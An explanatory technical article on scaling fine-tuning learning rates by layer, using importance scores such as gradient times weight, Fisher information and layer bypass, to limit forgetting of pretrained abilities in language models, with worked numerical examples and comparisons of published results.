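# Scaling learning rates by layer to protect pretrained knowledge during fine-tuning

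## Fine-tuning, learning rates and forgetting

Pretraining gives a neural network general abilities, and fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples to teach it something specific. For example, a language model pretrained on a vast range of text might be fine-tuned on medical records or customer complaints. The model usually gets better at the new task but often gets worse at things it could do before. One proposed remedy is to scale the learning rate by layer, so that the layers that matter most to the old abilities change slowly and the rest change at closer to the normal speed.

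In this field, "pretrained" loosely describes any model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question, including one already trained to follow instructions.

### Layers, loss and the update step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part lets each position in the text draw on information from other positions, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to its input, so a layer adjusts the numbers it receives.

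All the layers have the same structure, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it makes sense to treat layers differently. The original transformer had two stacks of six layers. Meta's Llama 3 models have 32, 80 or 126 layers, depending on their size, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 90% gives 0.11. The gradient then has one entry for each weight, which tells how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. An update step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

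new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A model with two weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, multiplies each of its two inputs by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The new task consists of a single example with inputs 1 and 4, and the right answer is 2. The model's output is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is too high by 1. If the loss is half the squared error, it starts at 0.5. The gradient is the error times each input, which gives 1 for w₁ and 4 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes w₁ to 0.99 and w₂ to 0.46, reducing the output to 2.83 and the loss to 0.34. With a learning rate of 0.2, the step overshoots, so the output falls to −0.4 and the loss rises to 2.88.

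Now suppose this model had also learned an older task, for which it gave the correct answer, exactly 0.5, for inputs 0 and 1. After the step at rate 0.01, it answers 0.46. The new data was unrelated to the older task, but the answer changed because both tasks use w₂.

### What the learning rate does in Adam

In plain gradient descent, as above, the size of a step depends on the learning rate and on the gradient, so w₂ moved four times as far as w₁. Language models usually train with Adam or a close variant, where things work differently. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. The step is

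learning rate × (average gradient) ÷ √(average squared gradient)

When the gradient is steady, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about one learning rate whatever the gradient's size. Multiplying every gradient by 100 doesn't change the step, because the factor cancels. When the gradient keeps switching sign, its average shrinks towards zero but the average of its square does not, so the steps get smaller. In the two-weight example, the first Adam step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves both weights by 0.01, to 0.99 and 0.49, even though one gradient is four times the other.

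Under Adam, the learning rate roughly limits how far each weight can move in a step. Making a layer change less requires lowering its learning rate, because shrinking its gradients by a constant factor would leave its steps the same.

### Forgetting, retention and new-task performance

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them, normally with one learning rate for the whole network. Freezing instead holds chosen weights at their pretrained values, which amounts to a learning rate of zero. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weight matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 8 numbers wide, that means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

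Forgetting is the drop in performance on a model's original abilities that fine-tuning causes. Retention is how well the fine-tuned model performs on those abilities compared with the model before fine-tuning, and new-task performance is how well it does what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, traces the problem to work from 1989 and 1990, in which small networks that learned a second task lost the ability to do the first. The name "catastrophic forgetting" dates from that period.

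A recent case shows how lopsided the result can be. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took three open models and fully fine-tuned them on 40,000 English descriptions of meals, to estimate carbohydrates, fat, protein and energy. They used AdamW, the common variant of Adam, for 1,570 steps. The prompt told the model to explain its estimate in the user's language, and to point out any input that had nothing to do with food. The averages over the three models were:

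| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition error, English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Nutrition error, other languages (lower is better) | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Recognises that an input is not food | 98.8% | 22.6% |
| Explains in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Fine-tuning cut the error on English meals by more than half, but a fine-tuned model given the text "Hello, world!" would assign it a carbohydrate value. Qwen3-8B was the worst of the three models at spotting such inputs, and its score fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers for this model.

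Tang and colleagues scored the last two rows crudely, by searching for stock phrases such as "contributes about" and treating them as signs of an English reply or an invented meal. An English reply without these phrases would be counted as a reply in the user's language, so the "before" figures may be somewhat too high. That alone is unlikely to explain drops of 75 points.

The learning rate in these runs peaked at 0.00001, only a thirtieth of the peak rate used to pretrain the smallest of those Llama 3 models, and then fell steadily to zero. Adam limits how far each weight can move per step, so hardly any weight can have moved by more than about 0.008 over the whole run. These small movements across billions of weights were still enough to cause forgetting.

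### Why one number is not enough

Neither retention nor new-task performance is enough on its own to compare two fine-tuning runs. A model trained with a learning rate of zero retains everything but learns nothing, and runs with similar new-task scores can differ widely in retention. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to choose and fill in software tool calls, using different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each step). One of their settings scored 1.03 percentage points higher than another on the new task but 9.27 points lower on a set of older abilities. The tool test has 97 questions, so the new-task difference was about one question.

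Joshi and colleagues use the sum of new-task gain and change in retention as their main measure. This sum lets each point gained on the new task offset a point of retention lost. A gain of 20 points with a loss of 15 therefore scores the same as a gain of 5 with no loss, though few people deploying a model would consider the two equally good. Joshi and colleagues' second rule, which sets a limit on forgetting and then picks the run with the largest gain within it, suits many practical cases better.

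Even a retention score is an average, so it can miss changes in individual answers. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on general instructions and tested it on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model changed its answer to about a third of the questions. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for measuring forgetting question by question, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly after, then subtract the amount expected from guessing. Without that subtraction, answering yes-or-no questions twice by coin flip would show 25% "forgetting".

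None of these scores shows whether the knowledge itself is gone, because, as Harmon and colleagues note, a lost answer may only mean that the usual prompt no longer brings it out. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) supports this distinction, at least in a controlled setting. It trained transformers on sequences generated by a grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some of its rules removed. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the internal information behind it decayed only after much longer fine-tuning. The meal models are consistent with this result in one respect. Their nutrition estimates for non-English meals improved, so they could evidently still read the languages they had stopped answering in. "Forgetting" here means a fall in measured performance, whether or not the underlying knowledge is lost.

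### Slowing the layers that matter

Researchers disagree about how closely forgetting is tied to learning. Kalajdzievski, using LoRA on the Llama 2 chat model, found that forgetting rose nearly linearly as the loss on the new data fell. The number of trained weights made little difference to this relationship, and Kalajdzievski concludes that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights avoids the trade-off. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model with spare capacity can learn new material without changing its old outputs, and that forgetting depends partly on how the model is trained. When they moved small models from English to Spanish, a lower learning rate led to less forgetting at the same final loss on Spanish. Training took longer, however, and at low rates, halving the rate required about twice as many steps. Kalajdzievski's runs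 varied the number of trained weights and the length of training, so they do not rule out this effect of the learning rate.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network slows every layer, including those that matter little for the old abilities. Layer-wise scaling instead measures how much the pretrained model relies on each layer, and makes the layers it relies on most change less. The measurement gives each layer a score, called its layer importance. Each layer's learning rate is the base rate times a multiplier, where 1 leaves the rate unchanged and 0 freezes the layer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe this approach most clearly for language models in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*. They adapted text models to accept spoken questions and gave lower rates to the layers that mattered most for text.

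If each weight in the two-weight model represents a layer, we can give w₂ a learning-rate multiplier of 0.5 and leave w₁ at 1. The first Adam step then takes w₂ to 0.495 instead of 0.49, so the old answer, which depends entirely on w₂, slips half as far. But the loss on the new example falls from 0.5 to 0.47 instead of 0.45, because changing w₂ was also the fastest way to reduce that loss. In a real network, it is far from obvious that the new task needs to change the layers that carry the old abilities, or that a score can find those layers. Tests of the method therefore need to show whether it preserves old abilities and how much it hinders new learning.

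## Measuring which layers the pretrained model relies on

The most direct way to measure how much a model relies on a weight is to set that weight to zero and see how much the loss changes. Researchers measure the loss on a sample of text, called the probe data, which should represent the abilities they want to keep. A model with 8 billion weights would need 8 billion such tests, so researchers instead estimate each change from gradients and add up the estimates within each layer.

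### From one weight to a layer

Wang and colleagues take their estimate from *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019). Pruning removes the least useful parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster.

Suppose a weight has the value w and its gradient is g. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, and a standard approximation, the Taylor expansion, gives

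change in loss ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

Here h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weight moves. Leaving out the curvature term and ignoring the sign gives the first-order score:

importance of a weight ≈ |g × w|

One backward pass, the training step that computes gradients, gives g for every weight. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly as a weight goes from w to zero, so it works best for small weights. Molchanov and colleagues, who square the product instead of taking its absolute value, found that their scores had a correlation above 93% with a reliable estimate of true importance. But they scored filters in image-recognition networks, and a filter is far smaller than a transformer layer.

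Wang and colleagues get a layer's importance by adding up the absolute values for all its weights. For two invented layers with two weights each, the sums look like this:

| Layer | Weights | Gradients | Products | Sum ignoring signs | Sum keeping signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.10, −0.12 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| B | 2.0, 0.1 | 0.03, 0.5 | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Layer A is twice as important as layer B if we ignore signs, but less important if we keep them, because A's two contributions almost cancel. In theory, the signed sum is the right first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing a whole layer at once. But Molchanov and colleagues found that it tracked the true importance of large groups of weights very poorly, because gradients in a trained network average out towards zero.

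That tendency also causes problems when scoring single weights. The two-weight model of the previous section fits its old task perfectly, so its error and both its gradients are zero. This makes the first-order score for w₂ zero, even though setting w₂ to zero would change the answer from 0.5 to 0 and raise the loss from 0 to 0.125. The curvature term gives the exact increase, since h is 1 here and ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2024) drops the gradient term from its derivation for this reason and keeps the curvature. But curvature takes a lot of computation for a large language model, so pruning methods for these models use the gradient term instead, as *MoreauPruner* (2024) explains.

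The problem is less severe for language models because they never predict text perfectly. Suppose the old task has two examples, both with inputs 0 and 1, whose right answers are 0.3 and 0.7. The best single answer is still 0.5, and the gradients for w₂ are 0.2 and −0.2. Averaging the gradients before scoring gives zero, while scoring each example and then averaging the scores gives 0.1, fairly close to the true change of still 0.125. Molchanov and colleagues score small batches and average the scores, which preserves much of this signal. Wang and colleagues' formula, as written, takes the gradient over the whole probe set first, so some of the signal could cancel.

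### Other ways to score a layer

Fisher information scores each weight by the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the right output, without factoring in the weight's size. A layer's score is the sum over its weights. If the gradients in the table were of this log-probability on a single example, layer A would score 0.13 and layer B 0.25, the reverse of the first-order ranking. Fisher information measures the effect of a small change to a weight, while gradient times weight estimates the effect of deleting it. Fine-tuning makes small changes to weights and does not delete them, so in principle Fisher information seems the better match for setting learning rates.

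Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, measure layers directly. Their method adapts a model to medical or mathematical text by duplicating the layers that matter least to its general abilities and training the copies. To find those layers, they bypass one layer at a time:

importance of a layer = loss with the layer bypassed − loss of the full model

Bypassing a layer lets its input pass through unchanged. This method needs no gradients or linear approximation, and it captures how the weights in a layer interact. It takes one pass through the probe data for each layer and one for the full model, or 37 passes for Qwen3-8B. The gradient scores need far fewer passes but more memory, since they produce a number for every weight. However, removing a whole layer is a drastic change, unlike the small weight changes of fine-tuning.

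Zhang and colleagues also tried rank aggregation. They scored each layer's attention, feed-forward and normalisation parts separately, ranked the layers on each part, and combined the rankings. This stops one part with huge scores from deciding the result. But it discards how far apart the layers' scores are, which a scheme that gives each layer its own learning rate may need.

### Testing the score by deleting weights

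Wang and colleagues checked the first-order score by zeroing 3% of a model's weights at a time. They scored the weights on a thirtieth of their training data, then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on 500 separate examples. A model that splits its probability evenly among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10.

| Model and input | Nothing zeroed | Lowest-scoring 3% | Random 3% | Highest-scoring 3% |
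|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, text | 3.65 | 3.81 | 6.39 | 268,000 |
| 1B, speech | 2.08 | 2.18 | 3.85 | 114,000 |
| 8B, text | 3.12 | 3.19 | 5.47 | 260,000 |
| 8B, speech | 1.75 | 1.76 | 3.54 | 272,000 |

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 268,000 is worse than random guessing. The score clearly identifies weights that the model needs to function.

The size of the collapse is less informative than it looks, because changing a few weights can be enough to ruin a language model. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that disturbing even one weight in certain positions could destroy a model's command of language. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that multiplying a single weight of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model by four garbled its output. *Super Weights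 in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that a few such weights are critical in two OLMo models, and finds that zeroing weights picked for their size alone had no effect. If the top 3% contains a few of these critical weights, perplexity will rise enormously however well the score ranks the rest.

I would trust the comparison between the lowest-scoring 3% of weights and a random 3% more if it didn't have its own flaw. A weight close to zero gets a low score whatever its gradient, and setting it to zero has little effect. Wang and colleagues did not compare their score with a ranking by weight size, so we can't tell how much including the gradient improves the score. They also ran the test on models they had already fine-tuned for speech, whereas the learning rates depend on scores from the model before fine-tuning.

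The test's main limitation is that it validates a ranking of weights, not layers. A layer's total score could come mostly from a few extreme weights, or other layers could compensate for much of what it does. Wang and colleagues did not run the obvious check, which is to bypass the highest- and lowest-scoring layers and compare the damage.

### Where importance lies

The maps of importance by depth agree only in part:

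| Model | Score | Where importance is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (Wang and colleagues) | Gradient × weight | Later-middle layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Wang and colleagues) | Gradient × weight | Earlier-middle layers, then a gradual decline |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | Bypass | Early layers, mainly the first ten |
| Llama 3 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | Bypass | Early layers, with more spread into the middle and upper ones |

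Zhang and colleagues found that the second-to-last layer in all four of their models is an exception to the downward trend and matters more than its neighbours. They suggest that it gathers information just before the output, but did not test this.

The main reason to measure which layers a pretrained model relies on is that they differ between models. The larger models rely more on the early layers and the 1B model does not, so a fixed rule such as "protect the early layers" would have been wrong for one of the two models that Wang and colleagues studied.

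Even within a single model, which layers matter most depends on the test. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they only compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, only the first few layers were critical. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and late layers also did substantial damage. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-8B depended heavily on particular layers spread throughout the model, such as 6, 23 and 35 (the last layer, counting from zero), and accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

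Other removal experiments also suggest that reasoning relies heavily on the middle layers. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Falcon-H1, which combines attention with another mechanism for carrying information along the text. Removing attention from the early third of the layers lowered the MMLU score most, but removing it from the middle third reduced the score on maths problems to zero. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), skipping a middle layer disturbed the later layers more than skipping an outer one.

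Bypass scores like those of Zhang and colleagues measure the probability of the correct next token without having the model work through a problem, so they are likely to underrate the layers that long answers depend on. A learning-rate scheme based on these scores would let those layers change quickly.

A layer total also hides a lot of variation inside the layer. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *LoKI*, scored rows of one feed-forward matrix in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid relying on the gradient at a single point, they scaled each row's contribution up from zero in seven steps and averaged the gradients. The highest- and lowest-scoring rows were concentrated in the same layers. Zeroing the top 1% of rows cut average performance on six benchmarks by 36.7%, and zeroing the bottom 1% cut it by 11.4%. Lowering the learning rate for a whole layer would therefore protect its critical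 rows but also slow the rows with the most room to learn.

### Comparing the scores

In a preliminary experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of scoring layer importance. With each one, they picked the four least important of the model's 28 layers, duplicated them, and trained on medical text. They then tested general knowledge with MMLU and medical knowledge with the MedQA and CMB exams.

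| How they chose the layers | Layers duplicated | MMLU | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 62.57 | 48.39 | 63.67 |
| Gradient × weight, signs kept | 23, 24, 25, 27 | 62.63 | 50.19 | 63.85 |
| Rank aggregation | 22, 24, 25, 27 | 62.72 | 50.57 | 63.97 |
| Bypass | 22, 23, 25, 27 | 62.80 | 50.75 | 65.43 |
| Fisher information | 23, 24, 25, 26 | 61.84 | 49.15 | 64.13 |
| Evenly spaced later layers | 15, 19, 23, 27 | 61.60 | 49.32 | 65.55 |

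With all four scores, the chosen layers came from the last six, and bypassing gave the best results of the four. But the bottom row, which involved no measurement, has the highest CMB result in the table. Three of the four scores improved on it only by about one point in general knowledge. Fisher information, despite its better fit in principle, did worst of the four on MMLU and MedQA.

This is only modest support for using any of these scores to set learning rates. The experiment concerned which layers to duplicate, so it tested whether the scores agree on the least important layers. A learning-rate scheme also needs to identify the most important layers and have sensible values for those in between.

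### The choice of probe data

A score reflects only the abilities that the probe data tests. Zhang and colleagues used 580 multiple-choice questions, 285 from MMLU and 295 from its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. For the gradient scores, they counted only the gradient from the answer token so that the questions' wording would not affect the result. As an alternative, they tried 1,000 passages of educational web text in English and Chinese, counting every token.

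Using curated exam questions or web text as probe data made little difference to retention on Qwen3-1.7B, with MMLU at 62.80 for the exam questions and 62.85 for web text. The choice had a larger effect on new learning. Across four models and three medical exams, the curated questions gave the better result in all twelve comparisons, with a gap on CMB of 2.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.3 points for Llama 3 8B. Here too, the scores determined which layers to duplicate. The medical exams are also multiple-choice, which may have favoured probe data in that format.

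The amount of data seems to matter less than the kind. In the LoKI experiments, using a reduced sample of MMLU gave 97.57% of the same rows as using the full exam. Sampling noise was therefore not a serious problem there, but both sets of questions came from the same exam, so other kinds of text might give a different selection.

Wang and colleagues' probe data has a different problem, because it comes from the same voice-assistant dialogues they used for fine-tuning. They measured importance for text using written versions of the spoken questions. These dialogues exercise general conversation, which is an old ability, but they are also what the model is about to learn. The scores therefore don't distinguish the layers that need protecting from the layers the new task will use. Separate text that covers the old abilities would be better probe data.

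### Layer size and gradient scale

Wang and colleagues sum the importance scores of the weights in a layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues average them over each part within a layer. In most transformers every layer has the same number of weights, so sums and averages rank the layers identically. When sizes differ, the rankings can too. A layer of 200 million weights with an average score of 1 has a larger total than a layer of 50 million with an average of 3, but the smaller layer has three times as much importance per weight. The sum reflects the total damage that changes to the layer could do. The average also accounts for a drawback of protecting larger layers, which is that slowing them holds back more weights that could have learned the new task. The choice can't be avoided when scoring parts within a layer, because their sizes vary widely. In Llama 3 8B, a normalisation part has 4,096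 weights and a single feed-forward matrix has 58.7 million.

Typical gradient size also varies between layers, for reasons that may have little to do with what each layer contributes. In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) freeze the most important 1% of weights during fine-tuning. They measure a weight's importance by a running average of its squared gradients, which approximates Fisher information. Ranking all the weights of Llama 3 8B together favoured layers with large gradients and gave an average task score of 7.71 out of 10 across five tasks. Rescaling the importance scores to between 0 and 1 within each layer before ranking raised the average to 7.98.

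Rescaling every layer to the same range doesn't work for layer-wise learning rates, because it removes most of the differences between layers that the rates depend on. Multiplying the gradient by the weight helps somewhat. If a layer's weights were ten times larger and a later step divided its output by ten, the model would behave identically, but the gradients would be ten times smaller. Gradient times weight would stay the same, while Fisher information would fall by a factor of 100.

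### Importance that changes during training

Wang and colleagues measure importance once, before fine-tuning, and keep the resulting learning rates throughout. Lin and colleagues argue that a single measurement goes out of date. They trained Llama 3 8B on maths, code, logic, instructions and dialogue in turn, and compared the top 1% of weights at each point with the initial selection. The overlap fell to 78.3% a quarter of the way through training, 62.1% halfway through, 51.4% at three quarters and 44.7% at the end.

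About 38% of the original weights had dropped out of the selection. That is a lot, but Lin and colleagues misread their own measure when they conclude that more than half had. They divide the number of weights in both selections by the number in either one, so two equally large selections with 44.7% overlap share about 62% of their weights. Turnover was much greater near the output. On average, 41.2% of the selection changed in layers 25 to 32, compared with 12.3% in layers 1 to 8.

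Some of this movement must come from the changing tasks. Lin and colleagues compute importance from the fine-tuning data, so the scores change with the task being learned, and the top weights for different tasks overlapped by only 28% to 42%. They also tested the scores on an old task by adding small random changes to a sample of weights and measuring the effect on that task's loss. The scores' correlation with this effect stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 throughout training. This test is more relevant to fine-tuning than the 3% test because it changes weights slightly instead of deleting them, though both tests concern weights, not layers.

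A layer's importance may stay stable during further training even as individual weights within it gain or lose importance. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed layers from Qwen and Llama models before and after several kinds of further training. The layers that were critical for maths stayed the same, including one around layer 23 in the Qwen models. Measuring importance only once may therefore be less of a problem for setting layer-wise rates than for freezing selected weights.

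Wang and colleagues found that text importance shifted between layers after full fine-tuning on speech. In their 1B model, its peak moved to much earlier layers. In the 8B model, the pattern across layers remained, but importance fell in every layer. They see this shift as the main cause of the lost text ability, which goes further than their evidence. If they measured importance on the same dialogues they used for fine-tuning, the gradients may have shrunk because the model had learned that data, as tends to happen in training. Measured importance could fall for that reason alone, even if the layers' roles hadn't changed.

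Measurements can be repeated during training, as Zhang and colleagues do by updating their within-layer scores every 500 steps. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, updating the selection raised the average only slightly, from 7.82 to 7.98, with rescaled scores in both cases. Repeating the measurement could even reduce retention of pretrained knowledge. If fine-tuning has already damaged an important layer, the model may rely on it less, and a new measurement would then give that layer less protection.

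## Turning importance scores into learning rates

Importance scores have no natural units, so they can't serve as learning rates directly. Wang and colleagues first rescale them to run from 0 to 1, then subtract a fraction of the result from 1:

multiplier of layer i = 1 − λ × (I(i) − min I) ÷ (max I − min I)

I(i) is the importance of layer i, and min I and max I are the lowest and highest scores in the model. The rescaled score is 0 for the least important layer and 1 for the most important. The strength coefficient λ sets how much the learning rate drops for the most important layer. Each layer trains at the base learning rate times its multiplier.

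With λ = 0.4, the value Wang and colleagues chose, the least important layer keeps the base learning rate and the most important layer trains at 0.6 times that rate. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary full fine-tuning, and setting it to 1 would freeze the most important layer. A value above 1 would make that layer's rate negative, so training would push it towards a higher loss.

For four layers with scores of 2, 5, 10 and 4, the range is 8 and the formula gives:

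| Score | Rescaled score | Multiplier (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The average multiplier is 0.84, so the scheme lowers the average learning rate by 16% as well as changing the layers' relative rates. The size of this reduction depends on the scores. In a model with 32 layers of equal size, the average multiplier could range from 0.61, if all but one layer had the top score, to 0.99, if all but one had the bottom score.

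Each layer's multiplier depends only on where its score lies between the lowest and highest scores. Doubling every score conveniently leaves the multipliers unchanged, but so does adding 1,000 to every score. Scores of 100, 101, 102 and 103 give multipliers of 1, 0.87, 0.73 and 0.6, even though the layers are almost equally important and the differences may be noise. The least important layer gets no protection, even if the model depends heavily on it.

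### Where the value of λ comes from

Wang and colleagues write only that they "empirically set" λ to 0.4. They use this value for both their 1B and 8B models and report no results for any other. The only setting they vary is the width of the LoRA matrices in their comparison runs. No one appears to have published a sweep of λ for this formula since.

The closest evidence comes from pretraining. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of linear rescaling, but its score uses only the weights to estimate how well trained each layer is. The scheme raises learning rates instead of lowering them, from the base rate up to a chosen multiple. Multiples of 2, 3, 4 and 5 all gave better results than a single rate. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the same ratios between the fastest and slowest layers would correspond to λ values from 0.5 to 0.8. Their own ratio is only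 1.67. This suggests that layer-wise scaling can work at a wide range of strengths, but these models had no earlier abilities to protect.

Values close to 1 may hinder new learning. Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, tried 38 ways of slowing groups of layers in image networks trained from scratch. After one pass through the data, schemes that cut any group's multiplier to 0.01 or less lost about 1.2 points of accuracy beyond what the lower overall rate explained. These networks had no pretrained knowledge either, so the result shows how much near-freezing reduces new learning without testing whether it might improve retention.

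### When one layer dominates the scores

Because the highest score sets the scale, one layer with an extreme score can leave the others with almost no protection. If the score of 10 in the example becomes 100, the multipliers become 1, 0.99, 0.6 and 0.99. The two layers with multipliers of 0.99 are as important as before but train at almost the full learning rate.

Real models can have scores this uneven. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) replaced each layer of SmolLM2-135M, a small 30-layer model, with the average of its two neighbours. Replacing layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, while replacing any one of 20 other layers raised it by less than 30%. The exact figures are unreliable because the test text was only ten sentences, but the differences between layers are very large.

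The table below applies λ = 0.4 to these scores, first uncorrected and then after three possible corrections. The resulting rates are calculated from Wietrzykowski's measurements, and nobody has trained a model with them.

| Layer (counting from 0) | Rise in perplexity | Raw scores | Logarithms | Clipped | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63,419% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 9,871% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
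| 1 | 2,737% | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 28 | 212% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 17 | −0.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 30 | | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

With raw scores, the scheme barely lowers layer 1's learning rate, even though replacing that layer multiplies perplexity by 28. Taking the logarithm of the scores fixes most of this. A score based on the rise in loss, such as Zhang and colleagues' bypass score, already includes this correction because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

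Clipping lowers every score above a limit to that limit. The limit here is 310%, set by a common outlier rule based on the spread of the middle half of the scores. Five layers exceed it, so all five get the same full protection despite their different scores. Using ranks instead of scores spaces the multipliers evenly, however close or far apart the scores are, so a layer of middling rank learns noticeably more slowly even if it matters little to the model.

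The bottom row shows that the effect of λ depends on how the scores are transformed. At a λ of 0.4, the raw scores slow the network's learning by 2% on average, and the ranks slow it by 20%. Anyone who changes the transformation therefore needs to choose λ again.

Two of these remedies, clipping and rescaling, have some experimental support, though not in this setting. *Importance Driven Continual Learning for Segmentation Across Domains* (Özgün, Rickmann et al., 2020) used them in a network that labels regions in brain scans, where highly skewed scores had made training unstable. The paper reports that they made training more stable and improved performance, but gives no figures for this comparison. It also scored individual weights, and extreme scores are more common among individual weights than among layer totals.

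He and colleagues compared a linear map with ones based on square roots and logarithms. The linear map did best, with a perplexity of 17.02, against 17.16 for the square root and 17.14 for the logarithm. However, it raised rates to between one and five times the base rate, while the other two kept the average at the base rate, so the comparison tests the overall learning rate as much as the shape of the map. The embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, always scored so high that it distorted the rescaling. Leaving it out and setting its rate by hand improved results. The same treatment would suit a single layer with an extreme score.

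Wang and colleagues may not have faced this problem. They describe importance in the 8B model as peaking and then declining gradually with depth, which doesn't suggest that a single layer dominates. Printing the multipliers before training is still worthwhile, since a bad set is easy to spot.

### Two related rules

The idea of setting learning rates by importance is older than its use in large language models. Özgün and colleagues gave each weight its own rate:

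rate of a weight = (1 − importance) × base rate

Importance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the network's output responds to a change in the weight. The learning-rate rule is the same as Wang and colleagues' formula with λ = 1, applied to weights instead of layers. It has no strength coefficient to choose, but the most important weights don't move at all.

The network first learned from 13 scans from one dataset, then from a single scan from each of three further groups that differed in age, scanner or disease. The retention score is 1 minus the average drop in accuracy on earlier groups, where accuracy is the overlap between the network's labels and an expert's. The score was 0.903 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.960 with the importance-based rates, equivalent to average drops of about 0.10 and 0.04. Accuracy on each newly learned group was almost the same with both methods, at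 0.770 and 0.778. The results are encouraging but far from conclusive, because there were so few groups and only one scan from each new one. They also come from a coarser version of the rule, which averages importance over each filter (a small block of weights that detects one pattern) and gives the whole filter one rate.

Zhang and colleagues' ADEPT, which duplicates a few unimportant layers and trains only the copies, uses a similar rule inside those copies:

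rate of a part = 2 × (1 − importance) × base rate

A part here is a component such as an attention or feed-forward matrix. ADEPT recalculates importance and reassigns the rates every 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues say that the factor of 2 keeps the average rate roughly unchanged, but that is true only if the average importance is 0.5, counting each part in proportion to its number of weights. On the rescaled scores from the first example, the three rules give:

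| Rescaled score | Wang and colleagues, λ = 0.4 | Özgün and colleagues | ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.375 | 0.85 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.19 |

ADEPT's rule raises the average learning rate by 19% here because the average importance is 0.41. If the outlier were 100 instead of 10, the multipliers would be 2, 1.94, 0 and 1.96, so three of the four parts would train at about double the base rate. That could increase forgetting if those parts matter at all to the old abilities.

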